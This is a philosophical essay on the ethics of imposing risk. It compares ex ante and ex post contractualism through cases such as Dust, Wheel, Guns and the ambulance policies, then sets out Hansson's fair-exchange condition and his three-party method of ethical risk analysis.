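Most people would choose Florida, since losing a leg is not as bad as dying. An ex ante contractualist like Frick has trouble agreeing, because each Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying. On the ten-point scale, that is an expected loss of 0.00000025 points. People take risks of that size when they cross the road or swim in the sea. If losing a leg is a loss of three points for Johnson, his complaint is twelve million times as strong as any Californian's.

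If we added up the Californians' complaints, we would also have to let the football fans' combined complaints outweigh that of the injured man in the transmitter room. Otsuka thinks the cases differ because one Californian in Dust will suffer the whole harm, while no viewer suffers the total of all the viewers' disappointment. That Californian exists now, and only our lack of information stops us from naming them, as we can name Johnson. So their complaint is against dying, and it should count in full.

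In the second case, Wheel, no Californian has the gene. Instead, the second option places everyone in California under a giant roulette wheel in the sky, which spins at random and drops a ball that kills exactly one person. Before the wheel spins, there is no fact about who will die. Otsuka still thinks the government should choose Florida. An ex post contractualist can explain why by pointing out that someone will certainly die under the wheel, and that this person will have lost their life so that Johnson could keep a leg.

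Steuwer thinks the answer changes here, because in Wheel nobody faces more than a tiny risk until the ball drops. He asks what we would tell Johnson if he asked for whose sake he had lost his leg. If the government chooses Florida, the wheel never spins, so there is never a particular person for whose sake he lost it. An ex post contractualist can reply that this is common. A council that puts a railing along a cliff path never learns whom it saved either, and nobody thinks the money was wasted.

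Steuwer has a better argument, based on what the victim herself could have demanded. Before the spin, a Californian would have had to accept a one in forty million risk rather than save herself from it if that meant Johnson would lose a leg. If she could not put her own safety first when she had every reason to be partial to herself, it is hard to see how she could complain that an impartial government did not put it first either. To resist this, an ex post contractualist has to say that the victim's claim on the government is stronger than her claim to protect herself, because the government, unlike her, knew that its choice would result in a death.

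### When nobody is certain to die

In Guns, the third case, the government can shoot the comet down with a weapons system that also points a gun at every Californian. Each gun has its own randomiser and fires with a probability of one in forty million. Each person's risk is the same as in Wheel, but it is no longer certain that anyone will die. The probability that none of the forty million guns fires is (1 − 1/40,000,000) to the forty-millionth power, or about 37%. So there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, a 26% chance that at least two do and an 8% chance that at least three do.

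Moreau's rule treats Guns differently from Wheel. Because we do not know that anyone will die, the rule counts only each Californian's own tiny risk, and Johnson keeps his leg. Otsuka, Steuwer and Rüger think it is arbitrary to draw the line there. In Steuwer's example, a coin toss will harm one person and benefit another whether it lands heads or tails, so on Moreau's rule the harmed person's complaint counts in full. But if the coin could also land on its edge, harming nobody, the harm is no longer guaranteed. The rule then gives each person only a discounted complaint, and may permit a toss that it forbade before, although nothing that matters to either person has changed.

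Rüger makes the same point with a game of Russian roulette, in which a villain points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at six people in turn. One of them is sure to die if we ignore the tiny chance that the gun misfires. He adds that we can hardly ever be completely certain of any future event, so a rule restricted to guaranteed harms might never apply outside philosophers' examples.

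The obvious repair is to weaken the victim's complaint gradually as it becomes less likely that there will be a victim. Steuwer calls this principle ex post discounting. For each way things could turn out, we rank everyone affected by the strength of their complaint. The person at the top of each list is "the worst-off Californian", the next is "the second worst-off", and so on. These descriptions pick out different people in different outcomes. Each position on the list has a complaint, which we discount by the chance that whoever fills it comes to no harm.

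In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying, which gives them a complaint of 6.3 points on the ten-point scale, about twice Johnson's three. The second worst-off has a complaint of 2.6. An ex post contractualist can therefore choose Florida in all three cases without treating a 63% chance as a certainty. The table shows where the government should put the hazard according to each view.

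| | Dust | Wheel | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one Californian dies | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Frick's ex ante view | California | California | California |
| Steuwer's ex ante view | Florida | California | California |
| Moreau's rule | Florida | Florida | California |
| Ex post discounting | Florida | Florida | Florida |

The discounting must apply to the size of the worst complaint, not to each kind of injury separately. Suppose that a chemical leak is certain to maim one person, who is equally likely to lose a hand, a foot, an eye or their hearing. If we discounted each injury separately, we would get four complaints at a quarter of their full strength, even though someone is certain to have a complaint of about full strength. Rüger instead takes the strongest complaint in each possible outcome, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results.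 He calls the total the expected strongest complaint and thinks we may choose an option only if its total is no higher than that of any alternative.

### Whether equal expected losses are equally bad

On average one Californian dies in Dust, in Wheel and in Guns. For Guns, the expected number of deaths is the sum of the chances that at least one, at least two, at least three and so on will die. These chances are 63%, 26%, 8% and a few smaller terms, which add up to 100%, or one death. One might therefore think that the three cases are equally hard to justify. Steuwer calls this idea Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss and thinks ex post contractualists have good reason to want it, since they usually accuse their opponents of a bias against statistical victims.

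Defenders of the ex post view disagree about whether a second death matters. Suppose one option will kill exactly one of two people, each equally likely to die, and another gives each of them a separate 50% risk. The second option has a 25% chance of killing nobody and a 25% chance of killing both. Otsuka holds that a second death matters as much as the first, so the two options are equally bad. Rüger prefers the second option because the chance that someone dies, and so has a complaint, falls from 100% to 75%. For a contractualist who refuses to add people's complaints together, a second complaint adds nothing. Rüger's answer fits this individualist restriction better, but it is uncomfortable because, if both people die, the second has lost as much as the first, and the other death does not make hers easier to justify to her. Steuwer shows that the conflict becomes severe with a gas that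 kills either all Californians or none, since each person then has only a tiny complaint.

Zameska (2025) rejects equal treatment for a different reason in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. In the example, we have to choose between two acts. In Gun, we point a revolver at someone and pull the trigger once. One of its six chambers holds a bullet, and the cylinder has already spun. In Box, we destroy a sealed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Either act has a one in six chance of killing one person, so the equal treatment principle implies that we might as well toss a coin.

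According to Zameska, we must destroy the box. Contractualists reason about people they cannot identify by imagining standpoints, such as that of someone who lives next to a waste site. A standpoint matters morally only because a real person occupies it. Zameska calls the standpoint in Gun definite, because we know that somebody is looking down the barrel, and the one in Box indefinite, because the box may be empty. If someone is in the box, two people have equally strong complaints and we can justify either choice. If the box is empty, we can justify destroying it, but not shooting at a real person, since that would protect nobody. Destroying the box is therefore the only choice we can justify in both cases.

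The argument is meant to apply to general principles as well as single choices. A principle of tossing a coin would lead to as many deaths in the long run as a principle of always destroying the box, but it would sometimes have us pull the trigger when the box is empty. Zameska says this would happen in about a sixth of cases, which looks too low. If the box is empty five times in six and the coin is fair, it would happen in five cases out of twelve.

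Zameska denies that the difference is one between chance and ignorance. Once the cylinder has stopped, the outcome is settled in both cases, and we just don't know what it is. If a quantum device determined whether the gun fired, the person in front of it would still certainly exist. Zameska also uses this to give a limited defence of our preference for identified victims. Knowing who someone is matters because we then know there is someone to whom we owe a justification, and the preference is no longer justified when we can be just as sure that an unnamed victim will exist.

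The argument is weakest in how it describes a standpoint. The person in front of the revolver certainly occupies the standpoint of someone at whom a gun is pointed, but has only a one in six chance of occupying the standpoint of someone whom the gun kills. Zameska gives this person a full complaint against death, on the ground that an ex post contractualist may not discount harms by their improbability. Rüger and Steuwer assume something less strict. Rüger calls a view that ignores probability altogether "naïve" and obviously implausible, since it makes a 10% risk of death as bad as certain death. If we use ex post discounting, the strongest complaint in both Gun and Box is one-sixth of a complaint against death. The two cases are then equal again, unless the chance that nobody is there counts for less than the chance that someone is there and nothing happens to them.

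The priority for definite standpoints is hard to accept when the box is larger. Suppose there is a one in six chance that it holds a hundred people. Zameska's view seems to require us to destroy it to spare one person a one in six risk, which would kill almost 17 people on average to save a sixth of a life. Zameska replies that the problem comes from contractualists' reluctance to add up different people's claims, which causes similar problems even without risk, and accepts that some readers may take the case as an argument against contractualism. Zameska also suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that its standpoint is empty, but leaves the details to later work.

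### Driving, flying and the size of the population

Ex post discounting makes the verdict on a risk depend on how many people one decision covers. Steuwer illustrates this with a pollutant in California's groundwater that will make everybody lose a little finger. A chemical would remove it, at a risk of death to each person of one in forty million. If the state decides, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, which outweighs the loss of a finger. But the counties have separate water supplies. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance that somebody dies is slightly over 1%, which may be small enough for the loss of a finger to matter more. Every county of that size or smaller could then release the chemical, and each resident would face the same risk that the state may not impose.

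The philosopher Joe Horton has a similar objection. If a villain threatens one child, it is better to let him give her a one in a billion chance of death than to let him cut off her hand. If he threatens a billion children and we make the same choice for each in turn, we will enter them all in a lottery that kills one of them. Horton thinks that a moral theory should not permit each choice while forbidding the whole series. Rüger answers that the ex post view does not permit each choice, because someone who knows that she will treat all the children alike should consider the chance that a child will die at the end, which is 100%.

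Rüger's reply works for a single person who makes every choice, but California's counties decide separately. A further reply could be that Scanlon's test applies to principles before it applies to acts. A principle that lets Santa Barbara release the chemical lets every county do so, and someone in the state will probably die under it. This removes the inconsistency, but if we have to count everybody whom a principle covers, the chance that somebody dies under it will be close to 100% for almost any risky activity, so discounting for that chance will make almost no difference. For example, a single drive to the shops has a tiny chance of killing anyone, but a great many people are certain to die under a principle that permits driving.

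This is the main objection to the ex post view. Bob's case illustrates it for driving, and flying raises it too, since missing a holiday abroad seems a weaker complaint than being hit by a falling aeroplane. Scanlon saw the problem in 1998. He thought people could reasonably reject a principle that demanded more than reasonable precautions, because it would be "too confining". But he had to say for whom it would be too confining. If we compare people one at a time, the loss of someone who has to take the train seems small compared with Bob's.

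Rüger discusses a possible defence, suggested by Frick, that enlarges that loss. The individualist restriction still lets us add up all the benefits one person gets over a lifetime, and almost everyone gains from a principle that allows ordinary risks. Rüger doubts that a lifetime of convenient drives outweighs someone else's death, and the person who dies is not among those who gain. Rüger also considers accepting that these activities are wrong. He thinks this might be right for some that bring small benefits now and great harm later, but not for all of them.

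He finds more promise in the idea that people can give up the complaints they would have afterwards. A patient who consents to surgery knowing that it may go badly cannot object, if it does, that the surgeon went ahead. The philosopher Alec Walen proposes that we treat people as if they had waived their complaints when an activity is in everyone's interest beforehand. This would allow Vaccine 2, and probably the traffic in Bob's city. An airline's passengers have more or less waived their complaints by boarding. The proposal is much less plausible for someone who lives under the flight path and never flies, since it relies on the activity being good for that person too. Rüger takes this as a sign that contractualists need moral reasons from outside their test, whichever view of risk they hold.

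Rüger also suggests relaxing the ban on adding up. He describes a choice without any uncertainty, in which either 999,900 known people each lose a leg or 1,010 known people die. Under the strict ban we must save the lives, even if the number of legs were a hundred times larger. Rüger is not sure this is right, and thinks that for a large enough number we should save the legs. If he is right, the ex post view is too strict about Vaccine 2 because the ban itself is too strict. Driving is harder to justify this way. A leg may be close enough in importance to a life for many legs to outweigh one, but a shorter trip to the shopping mall probably isn't.

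## Mixed views that count both the chance and the harm

Ex ante contractualists would let a villager die in a minefield to save a man's hand, and ex post contractualists struggle to permit driving. Two ambulance policies devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm have moved some contractualists towards combining the two views. Under the first policy, ambulances may speed on the way to hospital. Speeding will kill some pedestrians, but it will save five patients for each pedestrian killed. Under the second, a driver must not brake for a pedestrian in the ambulance's path if the delay would kill the five patients on board.

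According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although one person dies for every five saved under both. Kamm agrees with them. In a passage quoted by Fried, she points out that people often take small risks of death to improve their chances of survival, or for smaller benefits. It was in the pedestrian's interest to run the risk of being hit, but once the ambulance is about to hit him, being hit does him no good. Similarly, Kamm says it may be reasonable for us all to fund headache cures and accept a small risk of dying from a rare disease that nobody has studied. It does not follow that we may let someone die of that disease today, when we could save him, in order to cure headaches.

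Neither of the two main views easily separates the policies. Beforehand, each resident is five times as likely to be one of the patients as to be the pedestrian, so both policies improve everyone's prospects. If we compare harms instead, both cases weigh a pedestrian's death against a patient's death, and if numbers break ties, both favor saving the five. Frick's decomposition test requires the driver to justify herself to the pedestrian at the moment when he is certain to die, but by then the patients are also certain to die if she brakes. Anyone who rejects the second policy has to explain why the pedestrian's complaint is stronger than the patients'. Fried mentions one candidate, that the driver would kill the pedestrian but only fail to save the patients. But this distinction between acting and failing to act has nothing to do with risk.

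### Lenman and what the driver knew

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, argues that contractualists seem well placed to explain why it can be reasonable to accept a risk of a harm that nobody may inflict directly. As Suikkanen (2019) summarises the proposal in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, the victim objects after the harm has happened, but only to the agent's action as she could understand it when she acted. Someone killed by a speeding ambulance can then complain only that the driver put everyone along her route at a very small risk, whereas someone killed because a rule forbids braking can complain that the driver saw him and drove on.

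Lenman also holds that a policy must be acceptable to every person at every time. The pedestrian may have welcomed both policies when the city adopted them, but there comes a moment when he can no longer accept the second. At that moment, though, a patient on board can't accept being left to die either, so Lenman needs to show that the driver harms the pedestrian in some more direct way. He admits that directness is hard to define. The traditional answer gives moral weight to what an agent intends rather than what she merely foresees, and he thinks this is hard to defend. It would not help much here anyway, since a driver who refuses to brake foresees a death without wanting it, as the city did when it allowed speeding.

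Fried objects to any view that counts a harm in full when someone knows it is coming and discounts it otherwise. She uses a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that is much like the minefield. Only one person can remove a mine from a field. She will get pneumonia if she goes out to do it, but if she stays in bed, one of a hundred labourers will suffer an injury ten times as bad. The view counts her pneumonia in full because she knows it is coming, but discounts the injury because no labourer knows whether he will be the one hurt. Each labourer's complaint is then a tenth as strong as hers, so the view lets her stay in bed, which is the same mistake ex ante contractualism makes.

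Future people are in the same position as the labourers. Nobody can say which of them a present policy will harm, so their complaints weaken, while those of people alive now mostly do not. Fried thinks contractualists plainly don't intend this result.

Fried thinks contractualists have confused two questions, whether people may use everything they know when they assess a principle and when they should assess it. A contractualist who lets the pedestrian use all his knowledge still has to decide whether to consult him before he leaves home or when the ambulance is a few metres away. Fried suspects that we prefer the later time because it is horrible to watch an avoidable death, let alone cause one. Derek Parfit, whom she quotes, gives a better reason. He argues that rescuing known people in danger expresses solidarity with everyone in our community better than safety measures that save unknown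 people do.

Fried also doubts that the certainty of harm can matter as much as these views hold, because whether harm is certain depends on how many acts we count together. Lenman has suggested that an individual may drive because she imposes only tiny risks, but that governments must meet a stricter standard because some of the many people exposed to their policies are sure to be harmed. In that case, Fried says, a driver might be entitled to drive at 40 miles an hour on a street where the government ought to set a limit of 25. Yet the limit applies to the same journeys, with the same risks.

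If contractualists accept all this and keep the mixed view because it fits our judgments, Fried thinks they gain very little. People nearly always have to act while the outcome is uncertain for everyone involved, so the ex ante part of the view decides almost every case. The full complaint applies only in rare emergencies, and she thinks we tolerate it there because they are rare. If we faced the ambulance driver's choice as often as we face ordinary accidents, letting five people die each time would soon seem unacceptable.

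### Suikkanen and the burden of living under risk

Suikkanen keeps the ex post standpoint and never discounts a harm that has happened, but he adds that people can also object to having lived under a risk. In an example he borrows from Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun does not fire, Smith can't complain that Jones shot him, but he can complain that Jones put him in serious danger. If the gun does fire, Smith has that complaint as well as a much larger one about his death. Because both complaints are Smith's, we can add them without breaking the individualist restriction.

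Counting both the chance and the harm is meant to let an ex post contractualist choose Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1. Suikkanen counts the certainty of a paralysed leg as a far more serious risk than a 0.1 percent chance of death. If the risk of a paralysed leg is serious enough, a child with a paralysed leg has a stronger total complaint than a child who dies.

On the ten-point scale, paralysis is a loss of two points and death a loss of ten. Measured by expected loss, the paralysed child's risk is 2 and the dead child's is 0.01. The paralysed child's complaint is stronger only if a point of expected loss counts at least a little more than four times as much as a point actually lost. With a weight of 4.1, the totals are 10.2 for the paralysed child and 10.04 for the dead one.

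A weight of 4.1 seems too high. Smith's risk is a burden distinct from his death, since he could have borne the risk and lived. But a child who is certain to be paralysed loses the use of a leg, and it is not clear what further loss the certainty adds, let alone one four times as large. The high weight also brings back an ex ante verdict in Dust, where Johnson's total for his leg is now 3 + 4.1 × 3, or 15.3, and the Californian's is barely more than 10, so the Californian dies. Lowering the weight below about 2.3 reverses that result, but then we must paralyse a million children.

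Suikkanen could reply that the relevant risks are those of living under a general principle, and that anyone's chance of ending up in Johnson's place is small. This helps with the mine, because if we ask how often people in general would be in either position, staying in bed imposes the more serious risk as well as the more serious injury. But he also needs to count the risks of particular people, since he uses them to explain why a child whom we know a vaccine will not protect has a stronger complaint than a child who is merely unlucky.

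He does not fix the weight. He argues that some version of his view will match the correct verdicts about such cases, whatever they turn out to be. He offers this as a defence against ex ante contractualists, who can no longer say that the ex post standpoint leads to the wrong answers. But the theory then gives us little help in finding the right answer, because we have to know it before we can set the weight.

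His view handles the first ambulance policy well. A ban on speeding would expose each resident to five times the risk of death that speeding does, so a patient who died in a slow ambulance would have the stronger complaint. For the second policy, we could use an idea he applies to the trapped miner. People have reason to want assurance that others will help them in an emergency, so the company that leaves the miner in his shaft breaks that assurance as well as letting him die. A pedestrian has reason to want a similar assurance that drivers who can see him won't run him over. But the patients were relying on the ambulance, and the rule against braking reduces everybody's risk. To reject that rule, we have to say that an assurance against being knowingly run over matters much more than an assurance of rescue.

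Suikkanen also thinks he can do without the outside principle that Frick needed when the number of future miners became large. With a hundred future miners, he thinks the broken assurance is enough to favour rescue. With a million, safety work would save about 20,000 lives, and he thinks the danger of living under a rule that requires rescue then outweighs the broken assurance. The safety work cuts each miner's risk by the same amount in both mines, so the difference has to come from the general principles. He argues that a rule of always rescuing, however many people it leaves at risk, would make life much more dangerous than a rule limited to small cases. This depends on small cases being rare. If a million miners worked in ten thousand mines of a hundred, and each mine had to make the same choice, the limited rule would deny all of them the same safety work.

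### Steuwer and the people whose fate is settled

Lenman's view makes the strength of a complaint depend on what the agent knew. Fried goes further and treats all probabilities as descriptions of what is known or knowable at a given moment. Steuwer thinks there are two kinds of probability. Before someone tosses a fair coin, it has a one in two objective chance of landing heads, and nothing has yet determined which way it will land. Once the coin has landed and she has covered it with her hand, she still gives heads a probability of one half, but this is an epistemic probability, which measures only her ignorance. If a lottery is won by whoever has the earliest birthday in the year and nobody knows the birthdays, everyone has an epistemic probability of winning, but the winner was settled before the lottery began.

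Steuwer discounts complaints by objective chance alone, so he treats Dust and Wheel differently. In Dust, the description "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" picks out the same person whatever happens. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be anyone, so nobody has a full complaint.

He defends the distinction by imagining the president explaining her decision. She could address the Californian with the predisposition, "whoever he or she may be", and her words would be meant for one particular person. She would not know the person's name, but a decision can be justifiable to someone without a conversation. If, before the wheel had spun, she addressed whoever the ball was going to kill, she would be speaking to nobody in particular.

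Steuwer calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless. He thinks a luckless victim has a weaker complaint because they could have survived, just as someone who loses a fair draw has less to complain about than someone who was never in it. His best evidence is a wartime story that its teller could not vouch for. On a Pacific air base, bomber crews had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half the planes had carried more bombs and only enough fuel for a one-way trip, the other half could have stayed out of danger. Each pilot's chance of survival would have risen to one in two, but the base rejected the plan.

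Steuwer changes the case so that every pilot takes off and nobody knows which planes are loaded, and he finds this just as objectionable. It seems permissible on Frick's view, because every pilot's prospects improve, but wrong on Steuwer's, because the pilots in the loaded planes are certain to die. Still, a pilot who went on flying ordinary missions could fairly ask why he had to face a 75 percent risk of death so that nobody would be certain to die.

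This view permits the ambulances to speed, because nothing yet determines whom they will hit and every resident stands to gain. The pedestrian in the road has a full complaint, but so do the five patients, and Steuwer allows us to add complaints that are close enough in strength. To condemn the driver who doesn't brake, he would need a further principle, such as a right not to be killed.

His answer to Fried's mine case depends on whether each labourer already has his own plot, which Fried doesn't specify. If so, one of them is certain to be injured, and the person who would catch pneumonia by getting out of bed must do so. If they will wander over the field at random, each has only a 1 percent chance of injury, and the person in bed may stay there. This avoids Fried's objection because what people know about their own fate no longer matters, but it seems strange that the allocation of plots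 should matter so much. He accepts a similar result for vaccines, where a lethal side effect caused by random mutation counts for less than an equally common one caused by a genetic predisposition.

The view would be empty if the laws of physics determined every event in advance, since then every victim would be doomed. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A full physical description might determine how a coin lands, but nobody can choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. People can only choose to flip it, and at that level of description the result is open. He thinks the same is true of traffic accidents, so his view permits driving. A critic could object that the government in Dust cannot see the gene, just as a person cannot measure the force of her thumb. Steuwer could answer that the gene belongs to a particular person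 before anybody acts.

The difficulty he works hardest on is that three choices seem to form a circle. A vaccine would spare every Californian a two-month limp, at a one in four million risk of death each. About ten people would die, yet he thinks the government may use it. If the wheel drops ten balls instead of one, many people would rather Johnson lost his leg than have ten people die. But if the choice is between Johnson's leg and everyone's limp, a contractualist has to save the leg, because the limps do not add up. The deaths are then better than the limps, losing the leg is better than the deaths, and the limps are better than losing the leg.

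Steuwer breaks the circle by giving up the judgment about the ten balls. Each Californian faces at most a one in four million risk, and would have to accept it to save Johnson's leg. Steuwer grants that this leaves a bias against statistical victims. He thinks we should depart from contractualism if enough people would die, just as most philosophers allow us to override a person's rights to prevent a catastrophe. Below that number, Johnson keeps his leg even though several people die, and verdicts like this made the ex post view attractive.

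## Hansson's view that risks must be part of a fair exchange

Contractualists can tell Bob's widow that Bob stood to gain from the traffic that killed him, but in their theories his gain only weakens his complaint. Even if he had gained nothing, someone else's stronger claim could have justified the risk to him. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks instead that we may expose Bob to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair arrangement that leaves Bob himself better off.

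Hansson published this condition in 2003 and repeated the argument for it in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004). He starts with professional risk analysis and then turns to moral theories.

### Why the size of a risk does not settle who may bear it

Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of something bad by a measure of how bad it would be. They add up these numbers for everyone affected and compare the total with the total benefits. Hansson objects to this with the example of a polluting industry in Sweden. Swedes as a whole gain more from it than they lose in health, so it counts as acceptable. But the people who live next to it bear the whole health risk and get a much smaller share of the money. This unequal distribution doesn't affect the result, because a gain counts the same whoever gets it.

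He also describes a serious gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one repairman can stop it, and he would run a 90 percent risk of dying in an explosion. Letting the gas out instead would expose each of 10,000 people nearby to a 0.1 percent risk of death. About ten of them would die on average, so the analyst sends the repairman. Hansson says only that a rational person may refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights, and does not say that sending him is wrong.

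On the ten-point scale, the repairman's expected loss is nine points and each neighbour's is a hundredth of a point, so an ex ante contractualist must release the gas. An ex post contractualist sends the repairman, who has one chance in ten of surviving, because releasing the gas would almost certainly kill someone outside. The chance that everyone there would survive is about one in 22,000. Many people will find it hard to accept ten expected deaths for the sake of one man, even if they agree with Hansson that totals alone don't settle the matter. Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an easier case, in which either one person faces a 90 percent risk of death or each of a hundred people faces a 1 percent risk. Spreading the risk seems reasonable there, even though it raises the expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.

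Defenders of adding up expected harms often appeal to the long run. If a seat-belt law cuts a region's expected traffic deaths from 400 a year to 300, about a hundred fewer people will die each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents. Hansson accepts this, but the argument does not cover rare events, and it leaves open who may be made to bear the remaining risk of death.

Hansson thinks the underlying mistake is to suppose that we can work out the value of a risky act from the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes alone. This leaves out who does what to whom. If I risk a life to make a fortune, it matters whether the life is mine or someone else's. The encyclopedia entry compares throwing a brick at someone from a high building with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. These acts differ morally, and not only because the odds differ.

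### A right that can give way

Hansson therefore starts from the person at risk. He proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to a risk of harm, such as damage to their health or property. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it.

An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would forbid ordinary activities such as driving in a town where other people live. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm still violates the right. A threshold probability below which the right lapses would permit such activities, but Nozick thought that people who believe in these rights have no obvious basis for one. They hold that stealing even a penny violates a right, so they recognise no threshold for small harms. Hansson replies that we need not treat a small chance of a large harm like a small harm.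 He still thinks the threshold would have to come from outside the theory, because nothing in a theory of rights determines where to put it. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adds that a fixed threshold would ignore the benefits of taking a risk.

Hansson asks under what conditions we may override a person's right not to be exposed to risk, and he calls this the exemption problem. Because the right is overridden rather than cancelled, on his view someone who imposes a justified risk may still owe something to the people who bear it.

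Hansson considers two forms of consent as a way to justify imposing risks. Requiring actual consent would let everybody block everybody else, which he calls "a society of stalemates". You could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal, because the smoke adds to my health risks. *Risk Ethics* applies the point to industries that a society needs but whose emissions may disturb the people nearby. A few residents could keep such a plant from opening anywhere. Vetoes also don't help when every available option puts somebody at risk, since someone could veto each one.

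The other form is hypothetical consent, which asks what people would agree to in an ideal situation. John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought they would choose the society whose worst position was as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest average well-being. In his view, if a fifth of the population were going to be migrant workers, each chooser would treat this as a 20 percent chance of becoming one. Hansson concludes that people who handle risk by different rules may never reach agreement. If they all use the same rule, they will agree, but the rule alone then determines the choice and their agreement adds nothing.

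This objection only partly applies to Scanlon. He asks which principles people could reasonably reject, and the people in his theory can know who they are. But asking what people could reasonably reject doesn't settle the dispute between the ex ante and ex post views, just as asking what people would agree to didn't settle the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi.

### From weighing to exchange

Hansson reaches his own condition by testing simpler ones. The first allows a risk whenever someone gains more from it than the exposed person stands to lose, which would permit the Swedish polluter. The second requires that the exposed person herself gain more than she stands to lose. This protects the polluter's neighbours, but it would stop all traffic, because strangers driving in Stockholm put one another at risk without benefiting from one another's driving.

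Driving is acceptable because we exchange permissions. You may expose me to certain risks by driving, and in return I may expose you to the same ones. Bob and every other resident can then expect to gain far more than they stand to lose.

A rule that covered only mutual exposure to the same risk would let people trade "apples for apples, but not apples for pears". Hansson therefore imagines two factories. One is near your home and makes a product you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. The other is far away and makes a product you do use, and it slightly endangers its own neighbours, one of whom uses the product made near you. You and that neighbour each bear a small risk for the other's benefit. Any modern economy contains longer chains of this kind, so Hansson widens the rule to allow any risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed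 person's advantage.

Hansson adds a clause about justice to deal with one more case. Suppose a society has an upper class of workers that leads a protected life and a lower class that does all the dangerous jobs. If the lower class is slightly better off than it would be outside society, the system works to its advantage. But Hansson thinks that people who bear risks can demand a fair share of the benefits, not just some benefit, so he also requires the system to be equitable.

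Suppose a smelter's neighbours don't work there or use its metal, and no other industry takes risks on their behalf. Each of the 1,000 neighbours has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the fumes, an expected loss of 0.001 points. A million customers each gain 0.0001 points. The total gain is a hundred times the total loss, so standard risk analysis permits the smelter. Ex ante contractualism rules it out because one neighbour's complaint is ten times as strong as one customer's. Hansson's condition also rules it out, because the neighbours get nothing in return for the risk.

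The two views disagree if the factory makes a drug that one patient in another country will certainly die without. The patient's claim is 10,000 times as strong as any neighbour's complaint, so the ex ante contractualist now lets the factory run. Hansson's condition still forbids it unless the neighbours get something in return. If they belonged to the same health system as the patient, they might need such a drug one day, and that chance could be enough. If they don't, the owners could offer them cheap electricity or a clinic. Hansson's condition protects the neighbours more strongly than ex ante contractualism does, but the patient will die if no deal is possible.

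Hansson thinks his condition changes what anyone who imposes a risk has to prove. Standard risk analysis requires them to show that the risk is worth taking, whereas his condition requires them to give sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms. Smith. Contractualists ask for the same kind of justification, but under their theory Ms. Smith may have to accept being worse off because someone else needed the benefit more.

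### How the wording changed

In the 2003 version, "everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk", but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system that works to the person's advantage. Read strictly, this makes a fair exchange sufficient to justify exposing someone but leaves room for other justifications. In the 2004 version, nobody should be exposed unless there is such a system, which makes the exchange necessary. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that give viruses and other pathogens new abilities, quotes the 2003 sentence and inserts "[and only if]". The encyclopedia entry returns to "if" and presents the exchange as part of a solution.

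The difference matters in emergencies. If the repairman goes in, he bears a 90 percent risk for other people's benefit, and if he stays out, 10,000 people breathe the gas. Perhaps neither risk belongs to a fair exchange. If so, and if a fair exchange is necessary, both choices are wrong, and Hansson's condition faces the same problem as the veto he rejected. Contractualists avoid this problem because they choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. A defender of Hansson would do better to use the 2003 wording and say that emergencies can override the right on other grounds, but would then have to say what those grounds are.

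In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson asks for more. The practice must keep seeking justice, which is more realistic than requiring it to be just already, and the exposed person must in effect accept it by using its advantages. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in a similar position could have without losing the benefits that justify the risk. The smelter's neighbours could have hearings, votes or seats on a safety board, so long as the smelter could still operate, but none of them would have a veto. The acceptance condition is less convincing. Almost nobody can live in a town without eating food that came by lorry, so using the advantages of traffic is poor evidence of agreeing to it.

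### Sorting people by role

The condition covers the exposed person and her benefit, but the person who decides is at least as important in practice. In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, Hermansson and Hansson (2007) separate the roles of being exposed, benefiting and deciding, and pose seven questions about how they relate. These include how far the exposed people benefit, whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair, whether exposed people have access to all the relevant information, and whether some of them cannot be informed or included in the decision.

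Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turned this into a three-step method. The analyst first lists the people concerned and their roles, which can overlap, and then looks for ethically problematic combinations of roles. Third, she weighs risks and benefits for each individual and examines how they are distributed, which rights are at stake and who has power over whom. She also considers people with lesser roles, such as experts and journalists. Hansson means this to supplement the usual calculation of probabilities and harms.

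At the smelter, owners who live in another city decide and benefit but are not exposed. Distant customers only benefit. Workers who live nearby benefit and are exposed but do not decide, and the other neighbours are only exposed. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to systems that process blockchain transactions away from the main chain, identifies two of these combinations as the most troubling. People who decide and benefit without matching exposure have an incentive to take risks and are harder to hold to account, and people who are exposed without benefiting or deciding have no protection.

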